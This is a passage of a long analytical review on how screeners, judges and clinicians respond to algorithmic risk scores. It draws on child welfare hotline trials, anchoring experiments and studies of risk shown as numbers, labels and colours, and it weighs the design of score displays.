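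The full trial is better evidence on that question. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who co-wrote the transcript study, published the trial's results in 2025. Access to the score made teams slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals and did not change how they treated low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills, discussing an earlier version, note that the trial randomised by team and day, so a family reported twice could have its score hidden the first time and shown the second. This makes later outcomes harder to compare. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, which was too small to detect effects on what happened to children afterwards.

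Teams responded slightly differently to high scores on the two screens, although both had a prominent number and a neglected chart. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, something other than the basic format must explain it, such as when teams opened the score.

### A screen with colours and labels

A large county elsewhere in the western United States adopted a similar model in December 2021, but showed its teams a colour from green to red and a label from "very low" to "very high" as well as the score. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used a regression discontinuity design to compare referrals with scores just below and just above each change of colour. For instance, a score of 14 was yellow and "medium", while a 15 was orange and "high".

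The trial found no effect at most boundaries between colours. Where the display changed from orange to red and from "high" to "very high", teams screened in more referrals and sent more of them to the more intrusive kind of investigation. The county had not told staff how to respond to any colour, so they may have read red as a recommendation.

Screen-ins fell at the border between "very low" and "low", even though the warning became stronger there, which suggests that some of these jumps are noise. The test also can't separate the effects of the score, colour and label, because the score rises by a point at every border and the colour and label change with it. Haim and Vaithianathan do not report whether the jump at red existed before the county introduced the screen, which would be the obvious check. They also describe problems with the county's data, including unreliable timestamps.

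Even so, this is rare evidence about colours and labels from staff making real decisions. It suggests that any effect of colours and labels is mainly at the top of the scale, where Douglas County's teams also paid attention to a plain number.

### Team discussion, the law and training

The lack of deference to the score in Colorado may have come from the screen, which showed a number and left the decision open, or from the staff's working conditions. Staff worked in teams, under strict legal rules, and their training warned them against relying on the score. Any of these conditions could have produced the same restraint even with a more forceful display.

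Team discussion is a plausible safeguard. A worker who wants to follow a score of 19 has to persuade the rest of the team, and anyone who has found an innocent explanation in the records can speak up. Team members also had the family's history, so they could check the score against its sources, as Allegheny's screeners did when the tool failed. But a group can also defer to its supervisor, who in Colorado was usually the person looking up the score.

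Grimon and Mills could not test this directly, because nobody in the trial decided alone. They compared teams of different sizes and found some signs that the gaps between disadvantaged children and others narrowed more with larger teams. The overall reduction in harm did not differ clearly by team size, and team size was not random. Haim and Vaithianathan also argue that group meetings make automation bias less of a concern, but the jump they report at the red border, if real, happened in group meetings.

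Elsewhere, a score has been shown to have more influence on high-risk cases. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who received a score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. Placements and services are different decisions from hotline screening, so the trial may not show how screeners would use a score without a team. Later maltreatment referrals fell, so the supervisors' response may have been justified.

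*Routinized Deference* (Wu, 2025) uses national data for 2010 to 2023 to argue more broadly that child protection staff under time pressure default to an algorithm's recommendation. After agencies adopted such tools, the number of investigations did not rise, and investigators confirmed maltreatment in a smaller share of cases. Deference could produce that pattern, but so could other changes in how agencies choose and investigate cases. National totals can't show what an individual worker saw on the screen or would have decided without the tool.

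The legal limits can help explain why screen-ins did not rise with the score, because the law determined the decision on some referrals regardless of the number. A red band or a "high risk" label would not have changed those decisions either. The limits can't explain the fall in harm, because they applied equally to families with and without a visible score.

Training probably mattered too, but it can't be the whole explanation. When the larger trial ended, supervisors correctly recalled that the tool summarised a family's history and did not cover every kind of risk. Douglas County's workers had three hours of training, but some admitted that they hadn't read the materials or didn't know which records went into the score. Several wrongly assumed that it included parents' criminal records, but the workers still rarely let the score change a decision.

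They did understand, however, that the score ignored the current allegation, and they repeatedly cited this to dismiss scores they disagreed with. Grimon and Mills suspect that the tool worked well because staff knew they had information it lacked. That advantage comes from the model's inputs, not from how the score is displayed. Allegheny's second version does include the type of allegation, so staff there might well give more weight to the same number on the same screen.

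## Experiments that changed the number people saw

In Allegheny, families with higher scores usually had worse histories too, so researchers struggled to tell whether staff were responding to the score or to the family. The Colorado trials showed or hid the score but never altered it. Psychologists who study anchoring give two groups the same case with different numbers, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the number. These experiments are less realistic, because the participants are mostly students, internet workers or lawyers judging an invented case, and they usually estimate a quantity, whereas a screener chooses between two actions.

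### Measuring the pull of a number

In the best-known anchoring experiment, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants first said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, then estimated the percentage themselves. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) reports that those who saw the 10 estimated 25 percent and those who saw the 65 estimated 45 percent.

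Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, developed a way to compare such effects across questions. Their *anchoring index* is:

anchoring index = (median answer after the high number − median answer after the low number) / (high number − low number)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the number had no effect on the answers, and an index of 1 means the answers differed by as much as the numbers did.

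Jacowitz and Kahneman chose the numbers by first putting their questions to a separate calibration group, which saw no number. They used the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, which are low and high but still believable. In a hotline version, one group of screeners might read a referral and rate the family from 1 to 20 without seeing a score. If the two percentiles of their ratings were 7 and 17, a second group would see a 7 before rating the same family, and a third would see a 17. If the median ratings of those two groups were 10 and 14, the index would be 4/10, or 0.4.

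Unlike the weight of advice, the index doesn't require a first judgment from each person, so it suits people who see the number before forming a view. But it describes a group, so an index of 0.4 could mean that everybody moved part of the way toward the number, or that some people copied it while others hardly moved. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* indicates that the available measures do a poor job of telling individuals apart, so an agency couldn't easily use them to find out which of its screeners are prone to anchoring.

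### Judges, prosecutors and loaded dice

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether a number that German legal professionals knew to be meaningless would still affect their sentencing. In one study, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for three or nine months on probation and were told that the number was random. Those who saw nine months gave longer sentences than those who saw three.

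In case some participants hadn't believed the statement, the researchers had junior lawyers produce the demand themselves by rolling dice loaded to give a three or a nine. The average sentence was about five months after a low roll and eight after a high one, an index of roughly 0.5. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), a review of this research, reports that 79 percent of the dice throwers said the demand was not relevant to their decision.

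A demand from someone with no legal training had a comparable effect. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report that judges who saw a demand for 34 months in prison gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who saw a demand for 12 months, an index of about 0.36. According to Englich, a first-year computer science student played the prosecutor who made the demand. It would be surprising if dice really influenced lawyers more than a person's proposal does. The dice study had only 52 participants and the random-demand study 39, so neither measures the size of the effect well.

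Experience didn't make the professionals in these studies less susceptible to anchoring. Experienced judges were more confident in their sentences than inexperienced ones, but Englich found no correlation between confidence and susceptibility to the anchor. A screener who sincerely says that the score doesn't affect her may therefore be wrong.

Another of Englich's findings matters for hotlines, where one person recommends and another decides. Defence lawyers who saw a higher demand from the prosecutor recommended longer sentences for their own client, although none of them reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor. When judges then saw both numbers, most of the prosecutor's influence on them came through the defence lawyer's recommendation. An Allegheny supervisor might likewise treat a high score and a screener's recommendation to investigate as two independent reasons for concern,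 even though the score had helped produce the recommendation.

Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. They measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, so a *d* of 0.5 means that the averages were half a standard deviation apart:

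| | Anchor compared with no anchor | High anchor compared with low anchor |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Lay participants | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant anchors | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The effect is still substantial after correcting for unpublished studies that found little. Professionals anchored slightly less than lay people, but chance could explain the difference, and the professional group included 244 law students. Every study in the analysis asked participants for an amount of money or a length of time, so none can show whether a number changes a yes-or-no decision.

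### Which results have held up

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 effects from across psychology and finds a large average effect that remains after correction for publication bias. The effect shrinks or disappears when the number is random, when people only encounter it in passing, or when they have a financial incentive. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, adds a preregistered study of 1,968 people, with the plan fixed before data collection. Anchoring was weaker among those who knew more about the subject, but incentives made no clear difference in this study.

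The evidence is weakest for numbers that people see only in passing. Some earlier studies reported that an unrelated number in the background could shift people's estimates. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) argues that the evidence doesn't support this claim, and notes that David Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a meta-analysis and new experiments. A screener is therefore unlikely to be swayed by the digits in a family's telephone number, but a risk score is different because the county wants her to consider it.

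Judges may be an exception. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026), in *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*, found that a street address influenced numerical judgments among 563 judges, a far larger group than in the German studies. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an older experiment in which judges decided how much to award a seriously injured person. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for falling short of a $75,000 minimum. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, and the others awarded $1,249,000. The motion reduced the average award by 29 percent, although it contained no useful information about the injuries.

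### What might happen when a screener sees a 17

Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring, and they make different predictions about a hotline. The older one, *insufficient adjustment*, is that people start from the number they have seen, move away from it if it seems wrong, and stop too soon. Suppose a screener thinks any rating from 9 to 14 would be reasonable for a family. If she sees a 17, she moves down to the first rating she finds reasonable, which is 14. If she sees a 4, she moves up and stops at 9. Her ratings differ by five points even though her view of the family is the same.

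On this account, the score affects a screener most when she is unsure. If she would accept only an 11 or a 12, her estimates after seeing the same two scores would differ by only one point. If she would accept anything up to 18, she would have no reason to adjust a 17. Hurrying should also strengthen the effect, because she would have less time to adjust away from the score.

Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed the other explanation, *selective accessibility*. A screener who sees a 17 considers whether the family could be a 17, and this brings to mind facts that fit, such as an earlier removal or an unexplained bruise. When she makes her own rating, she recalls those facts more easily than the help a grandmother nearby gives with the children. The score has changed how she sees the family, and it might also change the summary she writes for her supervisor. Extra time would not necessarily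 help, since she could spend it finding more facts that fit. Experience might not help either, because an experienced screener can think of more such facts.

In the last of their four studies, Englich and colleagues looked for this change in thinking. After rolling the dice, legal professionals sorted words on a screen as incriminating or exculpatory. Those who had rolled a high demand recognised the incriminating words faster.

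Neither explanation is secure. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) consider selective accessibility already falsified by other teams' experiments. They tested the prediction about hurrying in four preregistered studies with 898 participants, and a time limit did not strengthen anchoring in any of them.

The four studies are weaker evidence against insufficient adjustment than their null results suggest. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was too high or too low, and half of them had a two-minute limit for 30 rivers. The hints had a very large effect, but the limit did not increase it. However, most people with the limit got through only 12 to 17 rivers, so they spent roughly as long on each one as people without a limit. They also didn't report feeling more time pressure. The other three studies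 limited the time for each question, which is a better test, but anchoring was absent or inconsistent in two of them, so there was little effect for a time limit to strengthen. Only one study properly combines anchoring with a limit on each answer.

A simpler explanation is that people assume a number they are shown means something. Screeners are right to assume this about a risk score, unlike people who are shown a number from a spun wheel.

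### An altered recidivism score

Vaccaro and Waldo applied the method to a real algorithm, COMPAS, which courts in several American states use to score defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. In their first experiment, 225 internet workers each read 40 short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The profiles listed race, sex, age, charge and criminal record. The workers gave each defendant a risk score and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. One group saw only the profile, another also saw the COMPAS score, and a third saw the profile and the score with a warning that the score might overstate the risk for minority defendants.

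COMPAS on its own was right about 65 percent of the time. Participants were right 54.2 percent of the time without the score, 51.0 percent with the score alone, and 53.5 percent with the score and the warning. Chance could explain the differences between the groups (p was about 0.15 for each comparison with the score-only group). The participants weren't copying COMPAS, or they would have been right more often. But the result doesn't show that they ignored it, because accuracy would stay the same if the score led them to switch from right to wrong answers as often as from wrong to right.

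In the second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo showed one group each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by three points and the other group the score raised by three, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. A true score of 5 appeared as a 2 or an 8. Participants' own risk scores averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Vaccaro and Waldo report that the first group's average was 42.3 percent lower, but it was 35 percent lower. They seem to have divided the gap by the midpoint of the two averages instead of by the higher one.

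The reported average anchoring index of 57 percent also looks high. The averages are 2.08 points apart, and the displayed scores were six points apart for any defendant with a true score from 3 to 7, which would suggest an index of about 35 percent. The limits at 0 and 10 narrowed that gap for other defendants, and medians may have differed more than averages, so the reported figure isn't impossible. A range of 35 to 57 percent seems fair.

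Vaccaro and Waldo asked participants for a risk score and a yes-or-no prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend, but they report only the risk scores for the second experiment, so their results don't show how many participants changed their predictions. The display also gave a risk level in words next to the number. Raising a score far enough would presumably have changed the level too, so the words may have caused some of the effect.

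Vaccaro and Waldo expect judges to react much as their participants did, and they cite the dice study as evidence about judges. That study's participants were junior lawyers, though the study with the random demand did include judges. A more basic problem with the comparison is that a lawyer rolling dice knows the number is worthless, while Vaccaro and Waldo's participants had good reason to think the scores were real.

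### When following a score is reasonable

Collins objects to calling this kind of behaviour a bias. He criticises a 2022 study by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, in which internet workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class with the help of an AI system. The researchers told the workers that the system was 85 percent accurate and chose practice examples to match. In the main task, the researchers reversed eight of the system's 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58 percent. Many workers followed the reversed predictions, though those given 25 seconds per student did so slightly less than those given 10.

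Collins points out that the workers were using the information they had. In a second experiment, people without the AI system did better than people with it when the system was wrong and worse when it was right. Each measure that made workers less likely to follow bad advice also made them less likely to follow good advice, so overall accuracy barely changed. Collins adds that people in most such studies would do better by following the algorithm more.

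This objection applies to Vaccaro and Waldo too. Someone who sees an 8 from a program that courts rely on should probably judge the defendant a higher risk than someone who sees a 2. The experiment shows that the score caused the difference in the answers, but the anchoring index, like the weight of advice, can't distinguish anchoring from reasonable trust in the score.

A person who reasonably trusts a score will still be misled when it is wrong, and the family or defendant suffers the same consequences whatever the psychological cause of the mistake. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If people trust a tool because they were told it was accurate, more honest information about its errors might help, but it might do little against an effect that occurs even when the number comes from a dice roll.

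Incentives may also matter more than the number. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) reports experiments on bail decisions in which paying participants for accuracy didn't make them more responsive to a machine's advice, but paying them to follow the advice did. A rule that requires a screener to get approval before going against a label gives her a similar incentive, which a number alone does not.

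### From a rating to a screening decision

Allegheny's staff overrode many wrong scores, while Vaccaro and Waldo's participants shifted their ratings a lot towards altered scores. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a change in rating often doesn't change the decision.

Even an anchoring effect as strong as the one in the laboratory would be hard to detect in hotline data. Suppose screeners privately rate families from 1 to 20, the ratings are spread evenly, and screeners investigate every family above some cutoff. With an anchoring index of 0.35, each extra point in the displayed score raises a rating by 0.35 points. This changes the decision only for families rated less than 0.35 points below the cutoff, or 1.75 percent of families (0.35/20). Cheng and Chouldechova's adjusted estimates for Allegheny were 0.8 percentage points per displayed point over the whole period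 and 1.9 after the repair. The assumptions about ratings are crude, and the Allegheny estimates also reflect the facts behind the scores.

It would still matter to the families concerned. At that rate, a score three points too low would change the decision for about one family in 20. Staff could correct many larger errors and still miss some of these borderline families.

The effect on decisions could also be smaller than this calculation suggests. Bystranowski and colleagues discuss one theory, *scale distortion*, which holds that an anchor changes how people use a scale but not what they believe. If this theory is right, a screener who had seen a 17 would write down a higher rating without thinking any worse of the family, and she would make the same decision. A study by Röseler and colleagues may support this, because anchoring disappeared when participants had to choose between two options.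 But their task was to say whether a grid contained more of the letter b or the letter d, so the result is a weak basis for hotline policy.

Researchers have often studied ratings and decisions as if people's decisions followed from their ratings. In 2021, *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* listed as untested whether people's yes-or-no predictions of re-arrest can be inferred from the probabilities they give. The workers in Rastogi's study followed wrong advice on a yes-or-no question, but the advice was itself a yes or a no. That made it more like a label than a score, because the workers didn't have to work out what a score of 17, for example, implied before acting on it.

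Screeners also have far more information and time. Vaccaro and Waldo's participants had a few lines about each defendant and couldn't look anything up. If they worked at the pace of the pilot test, they spent about 22 seconds on each defendant. An Allegheny screener has about half an hour for a call and can open the family's records.

More information doesn't always protect people from anchoring, however. The German judges read witness statements and expert opinions as well as the law, and random numbers still influenced them. In the meta-analysis, anchoring effects were slightly smaller with long case descriptions than with short ones when researchers compared an anchor with no anchor, but not when they compared high anchors with low ones. Englich also describes an experiment in which legal professionals could tell strong defence arguments from weak ones, but their sentences followed the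 prosecutor's number rather than the quality of the arguments.

The difference may be whether the available information can settle the question. A judge cannot determine from witness statements whether a twelfth theft deserves five months or eight, so a number can influence the sentence. In Allegheny, the records could clearly show that a score was too low. When the records are less clear, a screener's position is closer to the judge's.

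An agency could test this without putting any family at risk by giving its screeners closed referrals with the full records and asking whether they would investigate. Half the screeners would see a score three points too high, and the other half would see one three points too low. A few screeners could see a number they knew was random, which would separate the effect of anchoring from that of trust in the tool. Nobody appears to have run this test with hotline staff.

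## Numbers, words and colours in other risk reports

Other researchers have shown people the same risk as a percentage, a count of people, a word or a colour, whereas the anchoring experiments changed the number and kept the format. Most of this work comes from forensic psychology, where experts tell hospitals and courts how likely a patient or an offender is to harm someone. The participants were clinicians, court staff, students and members of the public, and none of them was screening calls about children.

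### A percentage or a count of people

A 20 percent chance and "20 out of every 100" describe the same risk, but clinicians can react to them differently. For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) posted case summaries of psychiatric patients to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. In one comparison, clinicians read another expert's estimate of a patient's risk of violence. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, reports that 21 percent of clinicians would have refused to discharge the patient when the estimate was a 20 percent chance, compared with 41 percent when it was 20 out of every 100 similar patients. The odds of refusal were about 2.6 times as high with the second wording.

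Follow-up studies suggested that the two formats produced different mental pictures. Clinicians who read the percentage imagined one person who would probably hurt nobody, while those who read the count imagined violent patients, such as "Some guy going crazy and killing someone". Slovic and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many chose a bowl with seven red beans in 100 over a bowl with one in ten. They knew their chances were worse, but seeing more red beans made them feel luckier.

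The difference reversed when clinicians made the estimates themselves. Those using a frequency scale gave lower estimates, on average, than those using a probability scale. But for the same estimate, the clinicians using frequencies rated the patient as a higher risk. Both results would make sense if clinicians find one violent patient in 100 more worrying than a 1% chance of violence, because they would then give a lower estimate to express the same level of worry.

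The effect doesn't extend to all professionals. *Communicating Violence Risk* describes a follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. Only those who worked in forensic facilities were more cautious when the risk was given as a count rather than a percentage, or when the violence was described vividly.

It is hard to say which group hotline staff would resemble. The Colorado screens showed removal rates as percentages, and an agency could rewrite 48 percent as "48 of every 100 children like this one". That might make staff more cautious, but the predicted outcome is placement in foster care, which is less likely than a violent attack to bring a frightening image to mind. A screener has also just heard someone describe possible harm to a child, so she may already have an image in mind, and the wording of the risk may add little to it.

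### How likely is "high risk"?

A percentage and a count have the same definite meaning. In *Classification of Risk in Psychiatry*, Gale, Hawley and Sivakumaran (2011) tested whether "high risk" also has a definite meaning. They asked 252 mental health professionals, including social workers, to imagine that a very accurate computer program had calculated the risk of a bad outcome for each of 12 patients. The risks ranged from 0.0003 percent to 20 percent, and the professionals marked each as low, medium or high. Each of four groups of 63 considered a different outcome: a fatal assault, serious self-harm, losing a job, or brief nausea from medication.

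For the fatal assault, one professional used "high" only for the 20 percent risk, while another used it for a risk of 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000. Their cut-offs differed by a factor of 4,000. People agreed well about the largest and smallest risks but poorly about those in between.

The cut-off for "high" also depended on the outcome, though not consistently on its severity. The median was 0.9 percent for a fatal assault and 4 percent for serious self-harm, which makes sense if people set a lower cut-off for worse outcomes. But the median for nausea was 2 percent, lower than for serious self-harm.

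These figures cover only the 130 people who used the words in a consistent order. The others made at least one slip, such as calling a 2 percent risk medium and a 1 percent risk high. About 61 percent of the social workers were consistent, compared with 78 percent of the psychiatrists. Gale and colleagues left out the people who were inconsistent because they may not have understood the task. Disagreement about the words in everyday work could therefore be even wider than the results suggest.

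Allegheny's original "high" label corresponded to a placement rate of about 9 percent. More than half of these professionals would have called a 10 percent risk of serious self-harm "high", so by their standards Allegheny's use of the word was not strange for a serious outcome, though many of them would not have used it.

People also seem to judge a risk partly by its place on the scale they are given. In the first study in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan had 191 people, mostly students, read 32 descriptions of people with a mental illness. For each description, participants estimated the probability that the person would harm someone within three years. They then said whether the person was dangerous and whether doctors should force the person into hospital if necessary. Half chose from probabilities between 0 and 100% in steps of ten. The others had a scale with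 several very small probabilities and a top category of "greater than 40%".

| | Scale from 0 to 100% | Scale with small probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of harm | 44% | 12% |
| Judged dangerous | 37% | 31% |
| Judged to need forced treatment | 49% | 40% |
| Median probability at which "dangerous" began | 60% | 20% |

The new scale cut the average estimate by almost three quarters, but the yes-or-no judgments changed much less. In both groups, the typical participant began to call people dangerous about 60 percent of the way up the scale, whatever probability was printed there. Slovic and Monahan found the same when they repeated the study with forensic clinicians.

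The participants made their own estimates rather than reading a computed score, but a screener with the same habit would start to worry at a score of 12 or 13, which is ordinary for an Allegheny referral.

Individual participants also used different cut-offs. On the scale from 0 to 100 percent, some switched to "dangerous" at 30 percent and others only at 90 percent. Most were fairly consistent about their own cut-off, so a researcher who knew a participant's cut-off and estimate could usually predict the label. The researcher couldn't work out the estimate from the label, because "dangerous" covered every probability above the cut-off.

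Software applies the same cut-off every time it assigns a label, but human experts may not. Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008), in *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?*, gave questionnaires to 60 forensic clinicians, who disagreed about what the verbal terms for risk meant. The words they chose for one group of violent offenders also depended on which other group they were comparing it with.

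Different tools can still give the same person different risk labels. Blais, Babchishin and Hanson (2021), in *Improving Our Risk Communication*, discuss an earlier comparison of five tools for predicting sexual reoffending. Among 468 people, fewer than 5 percent ranked consistently as high risk or as low risk on all five.

The remedy they examine is a common set of five levels, each tied to a stated range of risk. In the lowest, fewer than 5 percent of people reoffend within two years, and in the highest at least 85 percent do. Blais and colleagues applied the system to a tool for general reoffending, using data on 2,390 people, and matched its scores to every level except the highest, which no score reached. Child welfare agencies could adopt something similar, so that "high" meant the same placement rate in Pittsburgh as in Colorado. This would remove the differences between tools, but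 screeners would still have to learn what the levels meant.

### Do people act on words more than on numbers?

A vague word can influence people more than a precise number. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* summarises an experiment that Jorge Varela and colleagues published in 2014. They recruited 211 people who had reported for jury duty and gave them a description of a sex offender with his result on the Static-99R, a widely used risk scale. He had a score of either 1 or 6, which the researchers expressed in one of three ways:

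| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Low | High |
| Comparison with a typical sex offender | Three fourths the rate | 2.91 times the rate |
| Rearrested for a sexual offence within five years | 9.4% | 31.2% |

People who saw the labels rated the high-scoring man as a greater risk than the low-scoring one. People who saw the rearrest rates rated the two men almost the same, even though one rate was more than three times the other. The comparison with a typical offender made only a small difference. Nearly 80 percent of those told that the low-scoring man's rate was three fourths of a typical offender's still said that he was more likely than other offenders to reoffend.

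Most participants seem to have made up their minds about sex offenders before they read anything. Ninety-five percent said the man would commit another sexual offence within five years. People with beliefs that strong may have seen a rate of 9.4 percent as irrelevant, and those who received the low score tended to dismiss the result as unimportant and hard to understand. Hotline staff have less reason to start with such a uniform belief, since they close a large share of their referrals.

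*Risk assessment communication difficulties* reports a similar pattern in a mock hearing on whether to commit a sex offender to an institution. Higher risk led mock jurors to vote for commitment more often when the expert used labels, but not when the expert used numbers. The jurors didn't distinguish well between the four levels of risk and apparently treated them as just "low" or "high". If screeners do the same, a display with four or five colours may work much like one with two. That would fit the results from the western county described earlier, where the colour boundary at red made a difference to screen-ins but most of the others didn't.

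However, *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message* (2023) did not find this effect of labels in an adapted version of Varela's experiment, with 166 people from the general population and updated reoffending rates. Participants rated the high-scoring offender as riskier, but seeing a label, a rate or a ratio made no difference. Their personalities and attitudes mattered more, and adding these to the analysis raised the share of variation it explained from 9 to 34 percent.

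Both experiments were small for the effects they tested. Varela and colleagues used six versions of the case, so about 35 people read each one. The later study would have had about 28 people per group if it divided them evenly. With groups of that size, the margin of error for the difference between two averages is about half a standard deviation. The later study could easily have missed a moderate effect of format, and the earlier one could have overestimated the effect.

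When Hilton and colleagues added terms such as "high risk" to numerical probabilities, forensic clinicians' hypothetical decisions didn't change. In Varela's test, by contrast, participants saw either a label or a rate. Hilton's result suggests that adding a label to a number would have little effect on professionals' decisions, though a modest effect would be hard to detect with 60 clinicians.

More recent work with court professionals also gives little reason to expect small changes in numerical format to matter much. Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, surveyed 298 judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and pretrial officers across the United States, who decided whether to release defendants before trial. Some saw a single probability of 30, 40 or 50 percent, and others saw a range of 30 to 50 percent. Their decisions didn't differ by format.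 The professionals interpreted the value in their own ways or made up their own criteria for risk, much as Douglas County's teams discussed the score and ignored the percentages beside it.

### Colour and the cut-off behind it

Red usually marks a cut-off. If screeners treat a red 16 as much worse than an amber 15, they may be reacting to the colour or to the agency's decision to put a cut-off between the two scores. A plain black line in the same place might have the same effect.

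Some evidence about colour comes from research on risk matrices, which are grids with the likelihood of an event on one side and its impact on the other. The cells often run from green to red. In *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu report studies in which people chose which risk to reduce. Participants favoured changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and those who were best with numbers did so most. Sutherland and Protopopescu advise against using colour in a matrix when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

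They don't give the size of the bias, and a screener decides whether to investigate a family, not which risk to reduce. Still, their finding about numerate people suggests that agencies shouldn't assume the colours won't mislead staff who are good with numbers. One possible explanation is that numerate people pay more attention to categories they think someone has calculated. If so, they would be responding to the cut-off, and the colour would only show them where it is.

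*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people. With an ordinary matrix, people correctly picked the worse of two risks in only seven of 18 comparisons. They got 11 right with a version whose cells grew larger as the risk rose more steeply. Labels that reflected the uneven steps in risk also helped people understand it, but a matrix wasn't always better than plain text. The equal steps of the scale from 1 to 20 hide the same unevenness. A bar whose segments widened with the risk might help screeners see it, with or without colour.

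Red by itself probably has little effect on how people think. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion* reviews experiments on colour, including a well-known line of research in which people briefly saw the colour red before a test, such as solving anagrams. Of the 50 results it lists from that research, 28 showed no effect and seven were mixed. However, those experiments used red as a background or a brief cue, so their findings may not apply to a red risk score, which carries a message, as a red traffic light does.

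An agency could separate the effect of the cut-off from that of the colour by showing screeners the same closed referral, with a score of 16, in different displays. One group would see only the number, another would see it just above a plain line between 15 and 16, and a third would see the same line with red above it. A difference between the first two groups would come from the cut-off, and a difference between the second and third from the colour. A fourth group could see 16 in amber, with the boundary moved up to 18. Any difference between the third and fourth groups would come from the score's side of the line and its colour together.

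Researchers have begun to test how people read scores from newer AI systems, though not in child welfare. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), people decided whether to rely on an AI system's answers to questions about images after seeing a score for the quality of its explanation. The same number appeared under different names, including a generic "AI confidence". People's reliance depended on the number, and the name made no apparent difference. But the names described what the score measured, not whether it was high or low, so the result doesn't show that a label such as "high risk" would also make no difference.

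*From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) reports how participants in Los Angeles County wanted a proposed AI tool to present a property's wildfire risk. About 53 percent chose a colour band, 27 percent a number and 20 percent a descriptive label. Participants also asked what "72/100 High Risk" meant, and suggested using numbers and colours together. People do not necessarily make good decisions with the display they prefer.

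### A 15, a 16 and a 20

Suppose a hotline shows scores from 11 to 15 in amber and from 16 to 20 in red. The Fords score 15, the Grants 16 and the Hales 20. The Grants appear in the same colour as the Hales, who score four points higher, but in a different colour from the Fords, who score only one point lower.

The loss matters most when the screener has information that the tool lacks. Suppose she learns from a school that an adult with a long record moved out of the Grants' home last year. She thinks the tool may have counted him and guesses that leaving him out would lower the score by two points. If she can see the Grants' score of 16, she can work out that it might need to be 14. The same adjustment for the Hales would give 18, which is still well inside the red band.

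If she sees only the colour, she can't tell which situation she is in. A two-point correction would move a 16 or 17 into amber but leave an 18, 19 or 20 in red. If all five scores were equally common, her discovery would change the colour for two red families in five. The real share is probably lower, because showing the highest score among siblings makes the top scores more common. She might reasonably conclude that her discovery usually makes no difference, and so give it too little weight in the Grants' case.

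For the Grants, different displays would allow her to infer different things:

| Display | What she can infer | What she can't infer |
|---|---|---|
| The number 16 | The family is one step above the amber band, if she knows the cut-off | How likely placement is |
| Red | The score is somewhere from 16 to 20, if she knows the cut-offs | Whether a small correction would change the colour |
| "High risk", with no definition | The tool puts the family above some cut-off | Where the cut-off is, or how far above it the family is |
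| A percentage or a count | How likely placement is for similar children | How the family ranks, unless she also knows the rates for other scores |

None of these displays would help her find out whether the tool counted the man who moved out, or whether two points is the right correction, so even when she sees the number, she is adjusting a precise-looking score by a guess.

The screener may also have evidence that the risk is higher than the display suggests. The Fords are amber, but a neighbour describes recent bruises on their youngest child. If the screener can see their score of 15, she knows that a slightly higher score would put them in red. With only the colour, she may assume a score near the middle of the amber band, around 13, and look for stronger evidence before she overrides it. The law or her own judgment may still lead her to send an investigator, whatever the colour.

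### The arguments for categories and for numbers

The usual argument for categories is that they save time. Any saving comes from not having to decide what a score means, since a two-digit number takes no longer to read than a word. This could help a supervisor who has six minutes for each referral, but only if the agency has chosen sensible cut-offs and staff know what they are. Otherwise, the screener has to interpret the word instead of the number.

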